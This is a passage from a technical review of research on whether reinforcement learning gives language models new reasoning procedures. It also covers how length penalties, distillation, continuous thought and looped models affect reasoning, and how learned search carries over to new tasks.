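Reinforcement learning clearly makes right answers more frequent, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives models new procedures. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they gave models many tries at each problem before and after this training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in k tries.

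The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

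The base models' success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest problems that the base model had solved and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

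*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which problems models could solve before and after training, mostly with 1,024 or more tries per problem. After unusually long reinforcement learning, one small model solved 48 problems it had never solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. Luck can move a problem near the limit in or out of reach, but it should do so about equally in both directions, so the net loss is probably real. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought by distillation, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning could have produced such chains in the first place.

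#### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, using another language model as judge. By this measure, the trained model beat the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. On easier problem sets, the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

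They also prove that GRPO makes sound chains more likely on average, provided that sound chains lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. If c is the current share of sound chains, α and β are the chances of a right answer from a sound and an unsound chain, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then the average advantage of a sound chain is

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is larger than β. However, the theorem is about chains the model already produces. It explains why sound reasoning becomes more frequent, which Yue and colleagues don't deny, but it doesn't explain how a new procedure could arise.

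*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) explains the difficulty with a result from learning theory. Unless the base model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability, training has to find them through an exponentially growing amount of brute-force search.

#### Tests where researchers know the starting point

With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly which procedures the training text contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, writing out a solution one rule at a time exceeded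 this limit.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each. Afterward, it solved problems at these levels within 16 tries. It had learned to combine several rules into valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", and it reused them across problems. These shortcuts weren't in its original training data.

Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO. It improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, because successful answers can contain invalid steps and the model copied those too. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes steps less likely if they are more common in wrong answers. Useful shortcuts appeared only if the original training had included reductions in long sequences, and the same number of isolated reductions wasn't enough.

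Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logic circuits. Four levels, with 40 circuits each, had problems too long for the token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of these circuits in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels within 16 tries. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that training had never required.

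*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how much a model needs to be able to do before reinforcement learning. Three small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and changing the first digit, and each model could do both almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. The table gives first-try success rates on new combinations, before and after all versions received the same reinforcement learning.

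| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, so it may not be a real exception. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. A model that had mastered both operations but had no such successes never learned to combine them.

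Other results fit this pattern. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems, but only if the model had first seen examples with two. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. However, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn new combinations of skills from reinforcement learning alone, so the amount of preparation needed seems to depend on the model and the task.

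#### Agents that gather information

The results may differ for models that use tools, because what they learn from one action can determine the next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to look up the director first. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested 100 such questions with 64 tries each. After reinforcement learning, five more questions became solvable and one stopped being solvable. The researchers call this a substantial expansion, but the net gain of four could easily be chance. On mathematics problems unrelated to the training, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable.

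*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. After reinforcement learning on search tasks, a model scored higher with two tries than its base model did with sixteen. That rules out a very small improvement, but sixteen tries are too few to settle the dispute, because the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of tries to match the trained models.

#### How frequent successes become new procedures

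Making existing behaviour more frequent can produce something new. Suppose a solution needs three shortcuts and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It will take all three together about once in a million tries. If training on easier problems that need only one shortcut raises each probability to 50%, the model will find the full solution about once in eight tries, and training can reward it directly. Short problems seem to have helped the graph networks of Saparov and colleagues in the same way.

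Reinforcement learning can therefore build new procedures if partial successes lead to them. Otherwise, it mostly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, and can make it lose rare solutions. It is unknown how far frontier models can get by building on partial successes, because most of the studies in this dispute used models with at most 32 billion weights.

### When the budget can grow

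R1-Zero's chains of thought became longer although its reward did not depend on length. Wen and colleagues suggest that longer chains were more often right, so training favoured them. If extra tokens are not penalised and lead to more right answers, training encourages a model to check its work and try again. The whole search no longer has to fit in a single forward pass. Each pass needs to do only one small part, such as proposing a step or finding an error, and the result stays in the text for later passes to use.

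The same training also turns some of the search into amortized computation. Wu and colleagues' model solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring problems on the first try before training and 96% after. With 2,048 tries per problem, it solved all of them both before and after training. If every problem had started with the same 12% chance, reaching 96% by sampling would have taken about 26 tries per problem and a perfect checker. Reinforcement learning ran many such tries during training so that later users would need only one, much as AlphaZero's training moves the results of tree search into its policy.

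Limiting how much text a model can write brings back the pressure that a fixed number of layers creates. The model that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained could write at most 256 tokens, so it couldn't solve harder problems by working for longer. Instead, it learned shortcuts during training that let it do several steps at once.

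## What happens when reasoning is made shorter or cheaper

A language model under pressure to write less can drop steps that never affected its answer, use a learned mapping from problem to answer, or carry out the same search in its activations. In each case, the developer sees only a shorter response.

Other evidence can separate these explanations. If the dropped steps were useless, deleting them from a chain of thought written before the reasoning was shortened should leave the answer unchanged, and accuracy should not fall on hard problems. If the model is using stored answers, it should succeed on problems like those in training and fail on unfamiliar ones. If it is searching internally, its activations should contain rejected options and their scores.

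A step with pointless wording isn't necessarily useless, though. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that solved reasoning tasks while writing only dots, because each extra token brings another forward pass. (These passes can run side by side, so they add computation without adding serial depth.)

### A price on every token

In a common reward design, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a response of ℓ tokens earns

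1 − γℓ if its answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.0001. On an easy problem, a model might be right 95% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 94% of the time with 500. The longer response earns 0.76 on average and the shorter one 0.89, so training removes text that the model hardly needed. On a hard problem, 8,000 tokens might give a 60% chance of success and 2,000 tokens only 20%. The longer response earns 0.12 and the shorter one 0.16, so the same price now removes work that would have tripled the success rate.

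With GRPO, the length penalty matters most on problems that the model always solves. If all eight answers to a problem are right, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a tiny penalty then has as much effect as a large one.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a high length penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The model lost 0.005 points per token, whether or not its answer was right. After 50 training steps, its average response on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. It lost nearly half of its correct answers on a harder set, GSM-Hard (accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%), and about a seventh on an easy set, MultiArith (from 97.8% to 83.9%).

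Training succeeded in raising the average reward on GSM8K, from about 0.15 to 0.21, because using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 points while the drop in accuracy subtracted 0.183. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the same change would have lowered the reward.

Other experiments also found that strong length penalties reduce accuracy. Under the harshest setting in *ExpThink* (2026), a right answer that was too long received no more reward than a wrong one. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned to write very short responses that were mostly wrong, and its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that under a stronger length penalty, the model lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

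In those experiments, longer responses were more often wrong at the start of training, and this correlation faded as the responses shrank. That would happen if the model dropped its useless text first and then began to cut steps it needed. Problem difficulty may also explain part of the correlation, since hard problems lead to both long responses and wrong answers.

### Pricing easy and hard problems differently

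Correct answers to hard problems need more text. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports averages of about 2,342 tokens for easy problems and 7,365 for hard ones. With one length limit for all problems, the model would have learned nothing from about 52% of the 3,000 problems in the sample. Setting a separate limit for each problem, based on the model's own correct answers, reduced that share to about 1%. But when the researchers trained a model, a single length penalty did better than every set of separate limits, and it shortened responses by only 5.9%.

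Several methods penalise length less on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the length penalty on correct answers by sᵏ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and k is a constant. If k is 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves one time in ten gets a tenth of the full penalty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) rewards longer responses on hard problems, up to a limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalises length only on problems the model has mastered, and reports responses 20% to 40% shorter with equal or better accuracy.

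*Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares six versions of Qwen3-4B. The paper's method, TRAAC, deletes the steps in a finished reasoning chain that receive the least attention from the marker that ends the reasoning, then lets the model answer again. It deletes more steps on easy problems. If the answer is still right, the shorter chain earns a higher reward. TokenSkip trains the model to imitate shortened chains, LC-R1 uses a second model to cut parts of the chain, L1-Max trains with a stated token limit, and AdaptThink chooses between reasoning and answering directly. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

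| Method | AIME | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% (9,200) | 68.2% (7,000) | 45.2% (7,600) |
| TokenSkip | 5.8% (9,600) | 27.7% (8,700) | 32.3% (7,800) |
| LC-R1 | 13.5% (2,600) | 56.4% (1,700) | 26.7% (1,500) |
| L1-Max | 30.1% (7,100) | 63.6% (5,800) | 43.2% (5,800) |
| AdaptThink | 36.6% (8,400) | 72.8% (5,800) | 44.0% (6,700) |
| TRAAC | 45.5% (6,700) | 79.5% (4,200) | 47.2% (4,200) |

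TokenSkip lowered accuracy and did not shorten the responses. LC-R1 shortened them the most, and it lost half of the original model's accuracy on AIME but only about a sixth on AMC. TRAAC's gains are partly due to the test's token limit. Singh and colleagues stopped every response at 10,000 tokens, and the original model averaged 9,200 on AIME, so it must often have reached the limit. A model that reasons equally well but more briefly would score higher under that limit. TRAAC also had extra training on mathematics.

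TRAAC provides some of the best evidence that models drop useless steps, because its training favours deleting steps only when doing so preserves the answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also supports this. A fixed penalty on every step badly hurt accuracy on AIME. Spreading the penalty evenly gave an average of 4,676 tokens, while focusing it on the steps that contributed least gave 3,486, with the same average accuracy of 53.4%.

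No one appears to have looked inside a model trained with a length penalty to see whether it still computes the steps it no longer writes. The accuracy figures suggest that mild penalties mostly remove padding, while harsh ones remove needed work. If these models had moved their searches into their activations, accuracy on hard problems should have fallen less under the harsh penalties. But a few models could have internalised some steps without anyone noticing.

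### Distilling long reasoning into short answers

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to move reasoning into the weights. They used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Both received a problem, but the teacher also received the first part of a chain of thought that had led to a right answer. The student generated a response, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. To match the teacher, the student had to continue as if it had already done the reasoning that only the teacher received.

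On GSM8K, this worked even when the whole chain was hidden. Qwen3-4B originally solved 94% of the problems using about 2,300 tokens per problem, or 86% with its reasoning mode switched off. After distillation, it solved 92% using nearly 300 tokens per problem, an eighth of the original number. That is slightly more than the original model wrote without its reasoning mode, so the distilled model was still writing out a solution. Most of the long chain was apparently unnecessary for problems this easy.

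The result was different for graph colouring, which involves colouring the nodes of a graph with a limited number of colours so that no two connected nodes match. This often takes trial and error. When the teacher saw the whole chain, the student wrote about 70 tokens and solved only 12% of the problems. Hiding 30% to 70% of the chain from the teacher worked much better.

Kalwar and colleagues also trained students by plain imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce finished answers.

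| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tokens on familiar graphs | Familiar graphs, 3 or 4 colours | Harder graphs, 6 colours | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | About 6,000 | 92% | 45% | 94% |
| Direct answers, by imitation | 68 | 88.7% | 11.4% | 0% |
| 70% of the chain hidden, distilled | 3,274 | 97.5% | 79.5% | 87.7% |

The model that gave direct answers behaved as we would expect of amortized computation. It nearly matched the original on familiar graphs while writing about 1% as much text, but it failed on graphs that needed more colours. Training had never included a fifth or sixth colour, which may explain some of the drop. The model lists its colours one after another, so each choice could depend on earlier ones, but it has no room to revise them. The distilled model that wrote half as much text as the original kept the ability to solve harder graphs and even improved on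 it.

These results cover only accuracy and text. Kalwar and colleagues noticed that the shortened chains read as if they began partway through an argument. The model may have internalised the earlier part, or it may have learned to skip a beginning that contributed little. The researchers report no probe of the activations that would show which happened.

Training data can have a similar effect without a teacher. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI trained models on concise answers to questions about images. Its largest model averaged 69.1% accuracy, against 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, and used a thirty-fifth of the compute per correct answer. Its responses averaged around 30 tokens, compared with 1,284 for Qwen. The two models got different questions right, which DatologyAI takes as a sign that brief answers aren't compressed reasoning. This is fairly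 weak evidence, because any two separately trained models would differ somewhat.

### Removing the written steps one by one

An earlier method removes the chain of thought gradually. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber first trained a model to write out every step, then kept training it as they deleted more and more steps, until it gave only the answer. Trained this way, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. With standard training, it couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits.

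*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a model of this kind, a two-layer transformer that multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly. In the first layer, each attention head picks out one digit from each number, and the model stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the model writes a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the products that digit depends on. The steps have moved into the activations, but they form a fixed procedure with no alternatives to choose between, so this is amortized computation and not internal search.

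The same work shows why the written steps help. A model trained only on the answers scored below 1%. It learned the first few digits and the last one, but never the middle ones, which depend on many products at once. Bai and colleagues then trained a model without written steps but added a training signal that made it track the running sum, and it reached perfect accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough for the task, but gradient descent hadn't found the solution without help, much as in the star-graph experiments.

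Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, asked what form the hidden steps take. Their models had to give the final total after up to 25 additions, with the total restarting from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. Four-layer transformers often learned to do this without writing out any steps, so they can't have used one layer for each addition. With the number of weights held fixed, wide networks learned the task more often than deep ones, which suggests that the models use parallel shortcuts that combine many inputs at once.

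As the researchers removed more steps, accuracy fell on sequences with an unusual mix of numbers, even when it stayed perfect on ordinary ones. Models that wrote out every step hardly had this problem. An earlier probing study, *LLMs Do Not Think Step by Step in Implicit Reasoning*, also found little trace of intermediate steps in the activations of language models that answered directly.

The best evidence that a network can internalise written steps comes from multiplication and counting, neither of which requires a model to compare alternatives. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a network can internalise a search.

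### Thoughts that never become words

Continuous thought removes the text but keeps the extra passes. Instead of writing a word and reading it back, the model feeds its final activations straight into the next pass. If hₜ is the final activation vector at one position, the next input is

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. According to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a method called Coconut gradually replaces parts of a written chain with such vectors, and another called CODI uses distillation. Each thought takes one forward pass and adds as much serial depth as a written token, so the model saves compute only if it needs fewer thoughts than words.

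A vector could hold several options at once, whereas a word commits the model to one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut's developers therefore described continuous thought as an implicit breadth-first search. This would be a case of internal search in a language model.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested the claim with a puzzle that Coconut's developers had designed to reward exploring several paths at once. The model reads statements such as "every dax is a wug" and must decide which of two categories something belongs to. GPT-2 solved 99.0% of the puzzles after Coconut training, compared with 85.3% when it wrote out its steps. When the researchers removed the continuous thoughts, it still solved 99.0%. Probes showed the final answer as the leading candidate from the first thought onwards. The model had learned to find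 the answer in a single pass and then copy it from one thought to the next. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing Coconut's thoughts had little effect.

Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simpler version of the puzzle, a two-layer model solved 94.5% of problems with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. This is the closest that continuous thought has come to internal search, because the model depended on thoughts that contained both the correct next step and other possible steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that some deeper models solved more problems without thoughts. An eight-layer model solved 53.0% in one pass, though a twelve-layer model solved only 34.1%.

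The pretrained models could evidently already find the answer in one pass, which takes less compute, and nothing in their training required them to use the thoughts. If that explanation is right, a network given extra room to search will do so only on tasks it can't solve otherwise.

### Running the same layers again

Looped, or recurrent-depth, language models apply recurrence before writing each token. The first few layers turn the text into activations h₀. A shared block of layers R then runs D times,

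h_d = R(h_(d−1)), for d = 1, …, D

and a few final layers turn the result into the next token. Suppose a model has two input layers, a shared block of four and two output layers. It stores the weights of eight layers. If it runs the block eight times, a piece of information can go through 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36 layers in order. The model has gained serial depth without gaining parameters.

A looped model can match the depth of a 36-layer network by reusing a smaller set of layers, but it still has to do the computing of all 36. Looping therefore saves storage, not compute, and a fixed inference budget doesn't automatically favour it. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models reason better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but describes them only as potentially competitive at the same inference budget. Models that start shallow and gain layers during training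 reasoned as well or better with less training compute. Looped models can also take more compute to train. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites one that took about as much as an ordinary model ten times its size.

It isn't clear what language models do with the extra loops. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that each loop goes through stages like those of an ordinary network, and that in many models the activations after each layer of the block settle to a fixed value, so later loops repeat nearly the same computation. If a model were searching through new options on every loop, its activations should keep changing until the search finished. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) questions whether more loops always improve predictions, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) notes that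 probes don't always find a readable series of intermediate results. Nobody has shown that a looped language model compares rival plans the way the recurrent network in Sokoban compares routes.

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that loops only at intervals. It generates text at normal speed, but after a fixed number of tokens it stops to run extra passes over the text it has just processed. These passes improve the stored activations that later tokens use. With two passes in total, a model with 1.2 billion weights predicted unfamiliar code as well as an ordinary model that had 2.10 times as much context to learn from. With four passes the factor was 2.39, so most of the gain came from the second pass. Response time rose by less than 3% with two passes and by 8% with four, but training took roughly two to four times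 the compute.

Models with extra passes did worse than ordinary ones at the beginning of a text, where they had to rely on knowledge in their weights, but overtook them as the context grew. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra passes make a model rely less on memorised knowledge. So a little extra computation can shift a model from stored answers towards better use of what it has read, which need not involve search.

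### Learning when to stop

A developer can let a system learn how much to compute instead of setting a length. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) does this with a tree search in which a neural network chooses every step, including which branch to explore. Ordinary code stores the tree and simulates the moves. Wang added an action that ends the search and a small reward penalty for each step. The network could then learn the value of computation through training instead of having to calculate it by Russell and Wefald's rule.

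The task was to fill a knapsack with the most valuable of nine items without exceeding a weight limit. The best possible total was worth 1 point. When the penalty for each search step rose from 0.0001 to 0.002 points, the average search shrank from 7.9 steps per move to 3.0, and the reward after penalties fell from 0.981 to 0.933. At every penalty tested, varying the amount of search did better than any fixed amount.

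When the network searched also depended on how the game was scored. In the basic game, with a penalty of 0.0005, it chose the first item without any search and searched more as the knapsack filled. When a perfect solution earned a bonus of 2 points, one wrong item could lose the bonus, so the network often used the maximum of 20 steps on its first move and fewer later. Like the Sokoban network that paced before risky pushes, it used its compute where a mistake would be serious.

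The learned rule performed poorly when the penalty was high. With a bonus of 1 point and a penalty of 0.008 per step, the network cut its search to 3.8 steps and received a reward of 1.212. A fixed search of nine steps would have received 1.600 after the same per-step penalty. Training had therefore shortened the search too much, unlike in the Llama experiment, where the shorter responses did receive a higher reward. A collapse in accuracy under a penalty can thus come from a penalty that is too high or from training that fails to find the best response to it.

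Because the tree is outside the network, we can see that the saving came from less search, though we can't tell to what extent better heuristics made up for the missing steps. The first move in the basic game must have come from stored rules, since no search preceded it.

#### Does learned effort follow real difficulty?

*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) tested this in looped models that vary the number of loops per token. One version sets the number before looping starts, and the other decides after each loop whether to continue. Training penalized expected depth but gave the models no information about difficulty.

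On artificial tasks, the models learned to use more loops on harder problems. One task was to list everything a given node in a graph depends on. The version that set its number of loops early relied mainly on a surface clue, the number of links leaving a node. The version that set it along the way used more loops when the traversal was deeper and more nodes were waiting, so it seemed to follow the progress of an algorithm. In two tasks where the researchers tracked training, both versions first used nearly all the available loops and cut back only after learning the task.

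The models could place their effort well without having learned a general method. On standard algorithms such as sorting, accuracy dropped sharply at input sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those the models had seen. The models spent the extra loops on these inputs and still got them wrong. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned separate solutions for particular sizes.

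On school math word problems, the models didn't use more computation for harder problems. The researchers added their method to a looped Llama model that normally runs eight loops, and tested it on problems with zero, one or two extra conditions.

| Problems | Eight loops: accuracy | Early decision: accuracy (loops) | Decision after each loop: accuracy (loops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 46.3% | 45.7% (6.1) | 43.7% (4.1) |
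| One extra condition | 23.5% | 24.1% (6.0) | 23.0% (4.1) |
| Two extra conditions | 5.8% | 5.8% (6.0) | 5.1% (4.0) |

Removing half of the loops lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, so most of this saving came from computation that wasn't helping. The flat allocation may not be a mistake, because with all eight loops the model solved only 5.8% of the hardest problems, hardly more than with four. A system that spends compute only where it improves the answer would have had no reason to use all eight on those problems.

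## Does learned search carry over to new tasks?

A learned search can carry over to larger instances of the same problem, to new goals in the same environment, or to new subjects. For a route-finding program, these would mean working on a larger map than its designers had in mind, accepting destinations that nobody has requested before, or helping with something other than driving, such as planning a factory's production. Success at one kind of transfer is only weak evidence of success at the others.

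### Larger problems of the same kind

Most of the evidence from small networks concerns problem size. The Sokoban network solved some boards larger than those it trained on, though only after researchers replaced its output stage. Models that had learned to trace short star graphs could trace somewhat longer ones. A small transformer trained by Abdulsalam and colleagues reused its shortcuts on strings that had previously been too long for it. However, the looped models of Moosa and colleagues failed on input sizes missing from training.

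These failures don't all have the same cause. The Sokoban network had a procedure that works at any size, and researchers could partly extend it to larger problems by strengthening a few weights, but the looped models apparently had no such procedure. A low score on larger problems could have either cause, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which.

### New goals in the same environment

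Saparov and colleagues' graph networks accept any goal on the map, which is unsurprising because each training example included its own goal. In Sokoban, the targets move from level to level, but the aim is always to cover them with boxes. Training never rewarded the network for doing anything else, such as clearing boxes off the targets.

A network's skill can also carry over without its intended goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it still ran skilfully to the end. Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of behaviour in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used more than 100 training sequences and 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as one of its causes.

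#### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
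- The probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who knows only which action the agent takes for each goal can then work out every transition probability P, with an error of at most

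√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The maximum error shrinks with the square root of the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and it grows as the agent becomes less reliable. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals has an error of at most 0.1, and one that can handle 5,001 has an error of at most 0.01. An agent with half the best possible success rate needs 101 sub-goals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the perfect agent with 51 sub-goals could be wrong by 0.006, six times the probability, so it may not have learned that the event can happen.

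The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent can succeed either if the door opens at most 10 times in 50 presses or if it opens more than 10 times. If the two options start with different actions, the agent's first action shows which outcome it considers more likely. Repeating this with thresholds other than 10 shows where the agent switches options. If it switches at about 15, the door opens about 30% of the time.

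This doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If a button opens the door 60% of the time and a lever 40%, the button is the best choice, and it would also be the best choice if the odds were 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the choices are optimal.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observable environments and less general agents.

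#### A model of the world is not a search

The theorem describes what an agent's choices imply, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. Someone could reconstruct much of a road map by looking up routes in the full route table, even though the table only stores answers. Richens and colleagues note that they prove a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

An agent can handle even long sequences of goals without search. In an environment with 20 states, a table of the best action for every pair of current state and target state has 400 entries. An agent with this table can complete any sequence of 50 target states by taking them one at a time. Either-or goals also require it to pick the option it is more likely to achieve, but a learned estimate of each option's chances might be enough for that.

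So a network that reaches many distant goals must have the knowledge that a search would need. The theorem does not establish how the network turns that knowledge into actions, so the network may or may not search. By combining their theorem with an earlier one, Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changes in an environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one, because the agent has to know what causes what.

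### From one subject to another

Researchers can test the third kind of carrying over with language models, because the same model can answer questions about mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Many of these tests compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, kept the task the same but changed its rules, a smaller step than changing the subject. In one task, a Llama model with 11 billion weights had to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model had to navigate city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows results under the changed rules when the model received its input as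 text. The card results are success rates. The navigation results are the share of individual steps the model got right, not the share of routes it completed.

| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (problems solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Fine-tuning almost destroyed an ability the model already had, presumably because the model learned to produce compass directions whatever the instructions were. Reinforcement learning helped in both tasks, but by only 3.5 percentage points in the card game. The model also needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that it would answer in the right format.

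*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in the other areas. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other subjects too, whereas supervised fine-tuning often made it worse at them. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

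This fits how the two methods work. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses the model itself produces, so it tends to leave other behaviour unchanged, whereas fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text it would rarely have written. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come partly from forgetting less, rather than from carrying a new skill over to other tasks.

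Some evidence suggests that training on logic puzzles can improve a model's performance in mathematics. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 5,000 puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Its scores rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two mathematics competitions. The AIME score started low, so the 125% rise represents few extra problems solved.

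A Qwen model that gets better at mathematics after training on puzzles may not have learned anything from the puzzles that applies to mathematics, so gains like these need a control. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about how to solve anything, so training must have brought out abilities or habits that the model already had. Other model families showed no such gain.

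How well training transfers also depends on the subject of the test. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 92,000 problems in six areas. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other areas. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained in the same area. Mathematics, programming and science are common in the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning, so the models probably already had most of the skills they needed.

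Training agents to look things up seems to carry over even less. Zhai and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning and found no net gain in unrelated mathematics.

These studies measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a search procedure carried over. A model could improve in a new subject because it checks its work more often, stops making careless mistakes, or finishes its answers in the expected format. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count how often the model tries and rejects alternatives in the new subject, and test whether its gains disappear when they prevent it from doing so.

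### How training spreads a strategy

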